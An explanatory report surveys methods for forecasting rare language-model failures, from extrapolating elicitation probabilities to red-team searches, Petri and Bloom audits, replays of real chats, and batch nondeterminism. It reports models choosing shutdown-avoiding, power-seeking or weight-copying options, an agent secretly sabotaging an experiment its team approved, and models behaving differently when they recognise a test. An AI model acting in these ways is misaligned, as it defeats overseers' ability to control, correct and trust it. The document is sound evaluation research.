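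## How can failures be forecast for prompts that were never tested?

A developer can measure the elicitation probabilities of a thousand prompts before releasing a model, but users may then send billions of others. Even if both sets come from the same distribution, the larger one will almost certainly include prompts riskier than any in the test. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability in a sample tends to grow in a regular way as the sample gets larger, so a tester can use a small sample to forecast how risky the riskiest prompt in a much larger one will be.

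### Extending a line through the highest scores

The method starts with the elicitation probability p of each test prompt. These probabilities are useful even if the test finds no failures, because they distinguish a prompt that fails once in 100,000 answers from one that fails once in a trillion.

Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −log(−log p)

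The score rises with p. It is −2.63 for a probability of one in a million, −2.22 for one in 10,000 and 0.37 for one half. The double logarithm comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow one of them, the Gumbel distribution. In that case, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls almost linearly as the score increases.

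Let Q(n) be the score that only one prompt in n exceeds. The share of prompts above Q(n) is 1/n, so the straight line is

log(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b

The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. Since log(1/n) equals −log n, solving for Q(n) gives

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Jones and colleagues find a and b by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test. They then extend the line to the number of prompts expected in deployment and convert the resulting score back into a probability.

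Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, 1% have an elicitation probability above one in a million and 0.1% have one above one in 10,000. Between these two points, −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. On a straight line, it falls by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, because adding a constant to the score multiplies −log p by a constant. It therefore falls to 6.1 for 10,000 prompts and 4.1 for 100,000, which gives a forecast of about 1.7% for the worst of 100,000 prompts. (Jones and colleagues print the formula for Q(n) with the wrong sign before b. Their version would give 99.6% here.)

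The same line can also forecast the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when each prompt gets one answer. Jones and colleagues calculate it by simulation, drawing ordinary prompts from the measured probabilities and very rare ones from the line. If every prompt in the example follows the line, the forecasts are:

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | Chance of at least one failure |
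|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.13% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 12% |
| 1 million | 6.5% | 74% |

The last column averages over all the sets of prompts that could occur. For 100,000 prompts, the aggregate risk is about seven times the forecast for the worst prompt, because many slightly less risky prompts also contribute.

A tester can also estimate how common it is for a prompt's elicitation probability to exceed a chosen threshold. Jones and colleagues call the share of prompts above the threshold the behaviour frequency. In the example, the line gives a behaviour frequency of about one in 2.4 billion for a threshold of one half.

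Small errors in the test greatly change these forecasts. If the top 0.1% threshold were 3 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts would be 6.1% instead of 1.7%. If it were 3 in 100,000, the forecast would be 0.27%. Fitting the line to ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it, because the ten highest scores vary a good deal between samples of prompts.

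### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. A version of Claude without refusal training wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base models. In most of these tests, the behaviour was one fixed harmful answer, because calculating its exact probability takes only one run of the model.

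The comparison method, a log-normal fit, assumes that the scores of all the test prompts follow a bell curve and predicts the highest score from their average and spread. The table gives the average size of the error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
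| Misuse: behaviour frequency (1,000 test prompts) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Misuse: aggregate risk (1,000 test prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, which is large, although 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The log-normal fit's error of 2.4 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 250. That fit also underestimated the worst-query risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

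The line forecasts the level that one prompt in n exceeds, and the highest of n prompts is above that level about 63% of the time. Even a perfect forecast of the level would therefore underestimate the worst prompt that often, whereas Jones and colleagues say an unbiased method would underestimate half the time. The line underestimated in 34% of cases, so it tended to be too high, which is usually the safer kind of error.

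To include other wordings of the harmful answer, the researchers ran a smaller test. They sampled 100 answers (500 for some substances) from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. Forecasts of the worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5. Forecasts of whether any prompt would have an elicitation probability above one half were right 75% of the time.

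The tests of misaligned choices used prompts that were not designed to cause harm. Claude wrote 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) for assistants with various jobs and personalities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was then given multiple-choice questions in which one option would increase its power, keep it from being shut down or copy its parameters elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the probability that the model chose that option.

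Across all these questions, the line's forecasts of the worst-query risk were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. Forecasts matter most when no system prompt in the test makes the misaligned option the more likely one. In those cases, the line was off by 14 points on average and the log-normal fit by 18. When Jones and colleagues combined the answers to ten questions into one measure, the two methods did about equally well.

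The errors here are much smaller than in the misuse tests, probably because a model is usually far more likely to pick a particular option out of two than to write one exact sentence. That leaves less room for error when the probabilities are measured in powers of ten. A model's choice between two written options may differ from what it would do in an open-ended task.

None of these experiments forecast failures for more than about a thousand times as many prompts as were tested. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, but checking this directly would require running that many. They also used prompts written by models instead of real users, and drew the test and deployment prompts from the same distribution, so the results do not cover changes in how people use the model.

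### New wordings of the same requests

Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from estimates that cover every answer the judge would flag. They used importance sampling to estimate the elicitation probability of each of 7,725 prompts, made up of the 25 rewordings of each of the 309 harmful requests described earlier. They then used a random 30% of the prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among the other 70%.

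This forecast needs no line. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

For example, if 1% of the test prompts have an elicitation probability above 10%, there is a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) that at least one of 100 new prompts will too. Angell and colleagues report that such predictions were reliable at different thresholds.

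This was a fairly easy test because there were only 2.3 times as many new prompts as test prompts, and a random split of the rewordings puts versions of almost every request in both groups. The result therefore supports forecasts for new wordings of known requests, but provides little evidence about new requests. The formula also gives a chance of zero for any τ above the highest estimate in the test, so a tester still has to extrapolate to forecast for a much larger deployment.

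### Why a forecast can be too high or too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out mathematically where the errors in the line come from. One source is how the method places the highest scores on the graph. It treats the highest of 1,000 scores as the level that one prompt in 1,001 exceeds. The share of prompts that actually exceed that score varies from sample to sample, and on a logarithmic scale it averages about one in 1,780. The scores therefore appear to rise faster with rarity than they do, so a line through the ten highest tends to be too steep and its forecasts too high. This bias is the same for every model, apart from a scale factor.

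The relationship may also stop being linear beyond the tested range. The forecast is too high if the scores of rarer prompts rise more slowly than the line, and too low if they rise faster.

The most dangerous error occurs when the test misses a rare kind of prompt. Suppose one prompt in 20,000 is of a kind that makes the model fail 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 100,000 prompts will contain about five. The line may correctly describe all the other prompts and forecast a failure rate of 1.7% for the worst of 100,000 prompts, but the true rate will be 90%. No analysis of the other prompts' scores can correct this error if those scores are unrelated to the missing kind.

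*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, an ICML 2026 abstract on the same method and experiments, says that forecasts are typically too high, and that low forecasts arise when the test misses a rare kind of failure. That agrees with the misuse results of Jones and colleagues, whose prompts for each substance all came from the same set of instructions. But Schwarzer and Niekum tested real prompts, which are more varied, using WildChat conversations whose prompts had been marked as toxic. They measured the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

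Schwarzer and Niekum used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050 for Qwen3-0.6B. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 powers of ten), although the second group was just eight times as large. They chose this example to show a large error, but it was only the ninth-largest underestimate across 40 sets of prompts.

A developer therefore cannot rely on the method to overestimate failures. Schwarzer and Niekum also point out that even a consistent overestimate is a poor safety margin, because its size depends on the number of prompts and the shape of the curve. They prefer that the developer start with an accurate forecast and add a margin of known size.

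### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that the line describes it better. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small test group and a large deployment group. Each time, they fit the line to the test group, measure how far it misses the highest scores in the deployment group, and adjust the model's parameters to reduce the squared error.

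A model could also become more predictable by failing more often. In one trial, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure on new prompts rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore ignores any adjustment that would raise a prompt's risk score.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on a game in which a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, must keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were of an especially effective kind, so a test group of 44 usually contained none and a deployment group of 891 usually contained at least one. They trained the model on 33 passwords and tested it on seven others, where the squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to keep the password secret reduced the error by a factor of less than 6, although it lowered the worst probability of a leak about as much as the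 method did.

The risk score covered only the first token of the reply, so the model could have lowered its score by revealing the password later in the reply. To check for this, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from a version with 4 billion parameters. The original model revealed the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none.

In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps. The new method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training for a better score reduced it by a factor of 15. The new method was clearly better only after the researchers added a simple correction to both sets of forecasts, which raised its factor to 52 and that of ordinary training to 26.

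On the real WildChat prompts, the first attempts ruined the model's replies. A version designed to change the model as little as possible left its replies normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

These experiments tested the training only on new prompts of the same kinds as the training prompts, so they do not show that it helps with a kind of prompt nobody has thought of. The test that the training is meant to improve has the same weakness. The training also requires scoring a deployment-sized set of prompts at least once, so it is most useful to a developer who will need many later forecasts from small tests. It does not help an outside tester who cannot change the model.

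### Reaching rare failures in stages

A tester can move towards the failing prompts step by step, tracking how rare each step is, instead of extending a line past the test results. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of this kind called RARETRAP. It needs only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial models whose internals are hidden.

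A failure rate is only defined for a stated distribution of prompts, and RARETRAP constructs one. A program draws 200 random numbers from a bell curve and uses a fixed rule to convert them into 40 tokens from a chosen model's vocabulary. The same numbers always produce the same prompt, so every prompt has a definite probability. The prompts are meaningless strings of characters from several scripts.

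The tester also needs a graded measure of how bad an answer is. Eshra and colleagues used the answer's length and, separately, how repetitive it was. They counted an answer as a length failure if it reached 20,000 tokens, which usually meant that the model had failed to stop.

RARETRAP begins with 1,000 random prompts. If too few answers fail, it keeps the prompts that produced the longest tenth of the answers and uses the shortest length among those answers as a threshold. It then makes small random changes to the numbers behind those prompts. If the answer to a changed prompt still reaches the threshold, it keeps the change. Otherwise, it restores the previous version. Once it has 1,000 prompts again, it sets a higher threshold in the same way. Each completed stage multiplies the probability by 0.1.

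In the first stage, the longest tenth of OLMo-3-7B's answers had at least 479 tokens. In the second, the longest tenth had at least 992 tokens. In the third, 38.5% of the answers reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of a failure was therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.385, or 0.385%.

This estimate took 2,800 answers. With the same number, plain sampling would have found about 11 failures and estimated the rate with a relative standard error of about 30%, so the stages helped only to a limited extent here. They help more when failures are rarer. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, RARETRAP used 3,700 answers to estimate that 2.3 in 10,000 prompts led to an answer of at least 6,000 tokens. Plain sampling with 3,700 answers would have found fewer than one such answer on average.

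Eshra and colleagues checked the method against plain sampling for four combinations of model, prompt distribution and behaviour, with five RARETRAP runs for each. In all four, the average of the runs fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling, as did most of the individual runs. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in these comparisons and say they have not validated the method for much smaller ones. The smallest probability they report anywhere is the 2.3 in 10,000 for Claude, so the results provide no evidence about one-in-a-million failures.

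The choice of prompt distribution can affect the estimate more than sampling error does. For Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimated rate of overlong answers was 54.5% with prompts built from its own vocabulary and 0.9% with prompts built from Qwen3-0.6B's. With the Qwen3-0.6B prompts, the rates for the ten open models ranged from 0.13% to 100%. Eshra and colleagues present these figures as a common measure for comparing models, and warn that they do not estimate how often failures occur in ordinary use.

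To apply the method to misaligned outputs, a tester would need realistic prompts and, as with the rewriting method described earlier, a score that rises gradually as an answer gets closer to failing. The method also has to reach failing prompts before it can finish, so it can miss a kind of failure that isn't close to any of the prompts it has kept.

### Estimates that do not require a failing prompt

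The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, wants to estimate the probability of a failure without finding a prompt that causes it. It is concerned about a model that behaves well on every prompt anyone tries but would cause serious harm in response to some rare cue. A search may never find that cue, and ordinary training cannot correct a failure that never appears in the training data. A method that analyses the network directly might still detect the failure if the network's structure shows that it is possible.

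In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) turned this aim into a test with known answers. They used small language models with greedy decoding and prompt distributions defined by exact rules. The task was to estimate the share of prompts that lead the model to produce a particular token next, when that outcome is rare.

The reference values came from running about 4.3 billion random prompts through each model, while the estimation methods could use only about 65,000 runs. The rarest events had a probability of about one in a billion, so each would occur only about four times even in the reference sample, which makes their reference values rough.

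Wu and Hilton compared two approaches. Importance sampling, applied here to prompts instead of answers, searches for prompts that produce the rare token. Activation extrapolation runs ordinary prompts and fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values or logits. Suppose the rare token's logit is on average 10 below the highest logit, with a standard deviation of 2. If the gap follows a bell curve, the token will have the highest logit only when the gap is at least five standard deviations below its average, or for about one prompt in 3.5 million. This calculation needs no example of the failure, but it depends on the bell curve holding for gaps far from those observed.

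Importance sampling, which searches for failing prompts, was the more accurate of the two approaches in this test, and both gave better estimates than plain sampling. But its success depended on the search finding such prompts, which would be much harder with a model that fails only when the prompt contains an unusual cue.

Direct analysis of a model's internal features could help estimate the probability of a failure that testing has not produced. Suppose a model causes harm only when three features are active at once, and each is active for one prompt in 1,000. A tester will see each feature separately in a modest sample. If the features are independent, all three will be active for one prompt in a billion, and the tester can calculate this without seeing them together. But if only the first two are independent, and training has made the third active whenever they both are, the probability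 is one in a million. A useful method has to find the links between features that affect the probability of harm, and a large language model may have a vast number of them.

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) set the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average behaviour from its parameters more accurately than random sampling can. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this work, describes the underlying conjecture that an algorithm using the network's structure should be able to estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well.

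The group has done this for simple networks with random parameters. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), basic networks made of successive layers. Its algorithm starts with a description of the input distribution and calculates approximately how each layer changes that distribution, without ever running the network on an input.

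In a test of rare events, the algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. Plain sampling with that many samples is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about one in 5,700. The algorithm's typical error was below 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller, or about one in 570,000. It remained better than every alternative tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithms often took longer than sampling in practice because the software was not optimised.

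The result does not yet apply to trained networks. The algorithm assumes that the values inside the network roughly follow a bell curve, then corrects for the simplest departures from it. Training can make much more complicated departures important. The researchers hope to track these by updating the estimate after each training step, but they expect this to be far harder than handling random networks.

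The Alignment Research Center has also tried small trained networks, including those in *AlgZoo*, its collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. For most of the larger ones, including one with only 432 parameters, the group would consider merely matching random sampling a major breakthrough.

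## What does a deliberate search for misbehaviour add?

A tester can search for rare misbehaviour by trying prompts, keeping those that bring the model closest to failing, and changing them further. This can find failures that no random sample of practical size would contain. It cannot measure how often users will meet those failures, because the prompts tried are not a sample of what users ask.

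### Existence and frequency

Suppose a group of similar prompts makes up a share w of real requests, and the model fails on them with average probability p. These prompts add w × p to the overall failure rate per answer. A search measures p for the prompts it finds, but not w.

A search that finds a strange 200-word prompt that gets a misaligned answer 90% of the time proves that the model can give such an answer. But the prompt will cause no failures if no user ever sends it. An ordinary question with a failure rate of 0.1% could matter far more, because it would cause 10,000 failures a day if it made up 1% of a billion daily requests. A search for the prompt most likely to elicit a misaligned answer would pass over that question.

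Jones and colleagues argue that searching by optimisation can find failures too rare to come up in practice. They say it can also miss failures if it varies the wrong part of the input or settles on a prompt that is better than similar prompts but not the best overall.

If random sampling finds no failures, testers can put an upper limit on the average failure rate, but the model could still fail every time on some prompts. A deliberate search that finds no failures gives no such limit, because testers don't know how likely the search was to find a failure that existed. They can get some idea of this by running the search on models with known faults.

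### Training a model to write the prompts

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, trains "investigator agents", which are language models that write prompts for another model. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained such models to imitate the distribution of prompts that lead to a given behaviour. By Bayes' rule,

P(prompt | behaviour) ∝ P(prompt) × P(behaviour | prompt)

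A good investigator therefore favours prompts that are both plausible and likely to bring out the behaviour.

Very rare behaviours make this training difficult. If the tested model almost never misbehaves, the investigator gets a reward of zero for nearly every prompt, with no indication of which prompts came closer. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) describes Transluce's solution, which is to draw answers from a proposal model, as in importance sampling, and calculate a "propensity bound". 3Blue1Brown's *Transluce*, a profile of the lab, describes this as a lower bound on how often and how much a model's answers meet criteria written in ordinary language.

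The mathematics is simplest for a yes-or-no criterion and a proposal model Q that gives only misaligned answers. The elicitation probability p is then at least the average of the weights P(y)/Q(y). Because the logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms,

log p ≥ average over Q of [log P(y) − log Q(y)]

The two kinds of false summary of the test log occur in a ratio of 8 to 2 and have a combined probability of 0.001. A proposal model that produces them in a ratio of 998 to 2 gives a lower bound of about 0.0008 on that probability. The bound also changes gradually when the probability of failure is one in a million, so an investigator can use it to guide the search long before any ordinary sample contains a failure.

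With this method, Transluce found open models that encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. Schwettmann acknowledges that the search does not show how likely such situations are in the real world. Transluce has been building simulated users to help estimate that.

*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) applied automated search to six newer open models and catalogued more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour. DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat, and another model, Inkling, made a sexual advance to a user who had asked how to clean grout. The researchers then sampled many more answers to estimate each pattern's rate, which ranged from 1% to nearly every answer. These rates are for the prompts in the catalogue, so a pattern with a 1% rate could cause more failures in use than one that appears every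 time, if users send prompts that trigger it far more often.

A search also finds the judge's mistakes. An early version of the researchers' judge counted advice to apply ice to the skin as encouragement of self-harm. Automated searches tend to exploit such mistakes, especially when real failures are hard to find. People therefore reviewed the flagged conversations over several rounds, and a model revised the judge's instructions until the judge's verdicts consistently matched the reviewers'.

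### Audits with simulated users

Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, tests longer conversations. A researcher writes a short "seed instruction" describing a situation to explore. An auditor model then plays the user, simulates the results of any tool calls and adapts to what the tested model does. Judge models score the finished conversation. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

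Bloom measures one chosen behaviour in more depth. As Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, explain, the researcher describes the behaviour, and one model after another analyses the description, invents scenarios, acts them out and judges the results. The two tools' published comparisons differ in several ways:

| | Petri 2.0 | Bloom |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the scenarios | Researchers write 181 seed instructions, and an auditor model fills in the details | A model, from a researcher's description of the behaviour |
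| What varies | The situation and the auditor (two models) | The situation |
| Conversations per tested model | 362, one per instruction and auditor | 300 per behaviour, in three sets of 100 |
| Settings of the tested model | Default sampling, with reasoning off for Anthropic and OpenAI models | Reasoning set separately for each behaviour |
| Score | Average rating from 0 to 1 for each trait, from three judges | Share of conversations rated at least 7 out of 10 |

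These scores don't measure how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that the absolute values depend on how many seed instructions give the model an opportunity to show the behaviour, a number it calls largely arbitrary. For example, if ten instructions give a model the chance to deceive someone and it does so in half of those conversations, its average deception score is about 0.03 with 181 instructions in total and 0.05 with 111. Comparisons between models are more meaningful because every model gets the same instructions.

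Petri's design also favours breadth over precision. It runs one conversation per instruction with each of two auditors, so a model that fails half the time in a given situation would still behave well in both conversations a quarter of the time.

Bloom's score depends on the model that runs the test. In one experiment, the tested model was told to become ever more cheerful during a conversation. When GPT-5 played the user, the tested model's rating was only about one point higher than that of a model without the instruction. The difference was about six points when the other models played the user. Changing how much the evaluator reasoned also changed the order of some of the tested models, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently showed the least bias towards itself.

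Gupta and colleagues also checked whether Bloom could detect known faults. They instructed models to show ten unusual behaviours and hid the instructions from the evaluator. Bloom clearly distinguished the instructed models from ordinary ones for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model already showed about as often. Faults a model is told to display throughout a conversation are probably easier to find than most natural ones.

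In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for serious failures and then estimated how often they recurred. In one scenario, a research agent at an AI company objects to an experiment that its team has decided to run. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of twelve models. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one, while the other ten models never did.

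For 11 failures in 20 runs, the 95% Wilson interval is 34% to 74%, so the behaviour is plainly not a fluke. For a model with no failures in 20 runs, the true rate in this scenario could still be as high as 14%. Lynch and colleagues also caution against using the results to rank models. They developed the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and a version tuned to another model might have produced more failures in that model.

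Another approach is to measure what changes a model's behaviour instead of how often it misbehaves. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) varied 12 features of 11 test environments and measured the effects on unsanctioned behaviour in 23 models. Half of the features were strategic, and these explained about as much of the behaviour as the non-strategic ones. The researchers took explicit precautions against circular analysis, the mistake of using the same data to choose a pattern and to measure its size.

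### Prompts optimised to detect bad training

A search can also produce a more sensitive test for emergent misalignment. In a small exploratory experiment in 2026, a researcher fine-tuned two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on mixtures of good and bad medical advice. When asked 400 open-ended questions, the models gave a meaningful share of misaligned answers only if all their training examples were bad. The researcher then had Claude repeatedly rewrite prompts to reveal misalignment in models trained on a smaller share of bad examples. The best of the new prompts began to detect it when half the examples were bad.

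The search had a control for prompts that draw poor answers from every model. An answer counted only if two judges both scored it at least 10 points lower for alignment than the answer from a model trained entirely on good advice. But the experiment covered only one family of models and one kind of bad data, and the researcher calls the conclusions exploratory. An existing set of questions about deception also worked better than the optimised prompts on the larger model.

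Even the optimised prompts did not detect mistraining at the lower doses. At a dose of 5%, the models' internal activations had already moved 28% of the way towards those of the fully mistrained models. This shift is not itself misbehaviour, so it is unclear whether the prompts missed a real risk or there was little misbehaviour to find.

### Searching for kinds of ordinary request

A search for whole categories of requests is more informative about real use than a search for single prompts. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched for categories such as questions in Chinese about family roles. For each category, one model wrote many realistic questions, the tested model answered them, and a third model scored how badly the answers violated a stated principle. The search favoured questions that did not openly ask for bad behaviour.

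The researchers tested seven models against 12 principles, such as not being sexist. For the same number of questions, their search methods always found categories with worse behaviour than random sampling did. They found that questions about the future of technology were much more likely to get answers about AI ruling humanity if they were in Chinese and asked for a sequential list.

A developer can estimate the missing w, the frequency of a category, by counting matching requests in real traffic. If one request in 50,000 fits the category and 20% of the answers to those requests are misaligned, a service with a billion requests a day will produce about 4,000 misaligned answers daily. For an individual prompt found by optimisation, w is usually too small to measure.

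### Replaying real conversations

Having a new model continue real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did with ChatGPT, gives a direct estimate of how often it will misbehave. A judge counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replays. After the model's release, the same judge examined real conversations with it, so the researchers could compare their forecasts with what happened.

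The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four model releases. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

Forecasts from the replays got the direction of change right 84% of the time when a real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The researchers also made forecasts from OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts chosen because they had previously led to misbehaviour. These prompts covered only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On the comparable cases, forecasts from the challenging prompts got the direction right 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the replays. Prompts chosen for past failures can therefore be a poor guide to how rates of misbehaviour will change in real use.

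Replaying conversations predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave about as well overall as simply assuming that its rates would match its predecessor's. The replays were closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. They are therefore most useful when the new model behaves differently from the old one, which a developer cannot know without testing the new model.

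The same judge produced both the forecasts and the measured rates, so their agreement does not show that either is right. If the judge missed half of all failures in both sets, the forecast would look perfect even though the true rate was twice the forecast.

Like any random sample, a replay can miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that one million conversations are unlikely to include a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million.

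Agents are harder to replay because their tools depend on files and services that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools, using the original conversation, a copy of the code, records of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. A GPT-5.4-based judge saw a real continuation and a simulated one, and tried to pick the real one. When the imitating model had all these aids, the judge chose the simulation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when it had none of them.

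Outside testers can replay public conversations instead. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 WildChat conversations to estimate failure rates for five OpenAI models. About 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories of failure most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools, than for the rest.

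Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from several companies by their answers to 10,000 WildChat prompts. For the 11 models that had published Petri results, the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. This is surprising because Petri tests models in invented high-stakes situations, while many WildChat conversations are brief and mundane. Both tests may reflect a general tendency to behave well, or Petri's overall score may depend mostly on common failures such as making things up. In the second case, a good overall Petri score would be weak evidence that a model avoids rare, serious misbehaviour.

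### When a model recognises the test

Artificial prompts are even less representative if the model recognises them as tests and behaves differently. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of conversations it takes to be real and 0.5% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 90% of test conversations, the measured rate will be just under 1%. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, the rate in use will be almost 4.8%.

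Current models can often tell tests from real use. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each was a test. It labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations from every group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real ones. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions. But a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it while working. GPT-5.2 said in its reasoning that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of conversations from two groups of alignment tests, and in 0.018% of real ones. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

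The evidence on how much this recognition changes behaviour is mixed. When Gupta and colleagues removed conversations in which the scenario was unrealistic or invalid, or in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to recognise the test, the model's measured bias towards itself rose slightly. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It interfered secretly in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8. Suspecting a test therefore did not prevent the misbehaviour, but 20 runs are too few to show whether it had any effect.

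Anthropic tried to make Petri's scenarios more realistic by rewriting the seed instructions and having another model reject implausible messages from the auditor. Together, the two changes reduced how often Claude models said they were in a test by a median of 47%. Most models' rates of misaligned behaviour stayed about the same, but several took fewer drastic actions that nobody had requested. Anthropic's reading of the conversations suggests that this drop occurred because the more realistic scenarios made opportunities to misbehave less obvious and some models missed them, not because the models had become more cautious.

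## What must a test report state for its numbers to be understood?

Two testers can send the same prompts to the same model and publish different failure rates. Readers can only find out why if both testers describe their sampling settings, prompts, number of answers and judge. Larsen found that even with the temperature set to 0, a second run often differs from the first, so variation between runs can still account for some of the disagreement.

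### Why greedy decoding can give different answers

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but the logits can change slightly between runs. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the total. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

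Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why the order of the additions varies. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the software divides up the additions differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a tester using a commercial service cannot control. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gives exactly the same result every time, and the result changes only when the batch size does. This contradicts the popular explanation that the variation comes from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order.

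These tiny changes matter when two tokens are nearly tied, because they can change which token is chosen, and one changed token can alter the rest of the answer. Suppose the two most likely tokens, A and B, have logits of 12.503 and 12.501, and a different batch size raises B's logit by 0.003. Under greedy decoding, A's probability of being chosen falls from 100% to 0%. At T = 1, if no other token is likely, it falls only from 50.05% to 49.98%.

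*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, describes a test in which Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical when the lab used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding this fix to SGLang, a program for running open models. Customers of a commercial service cannot choose the software it runs on. Anthropic warns in its documentation, as quoted in *GYROval*, that even at temperature 0 "results will not be fully deterministic".

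### How often does batching change a refusal?

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, ICML 2026 workshop) compared greedy answers to the same prompts under different batch conditions. Batching seemed to affect safety more than ability, as the label changed in 0.51% of cases for safety prompts and 0.14% for ability prompts in three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

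Later checks removed most of this contrast. Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent changes and found that only 17 were genuine, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. In many of the others, the model had refused both times in different words, and the automatic scoring had misclassified one of the refusals. In a larger comparison of 15 models, safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as ability labels. The rate for safety labels ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models. Of the 240 changes between refusal and compliance, 159 were from compliance to refusal.

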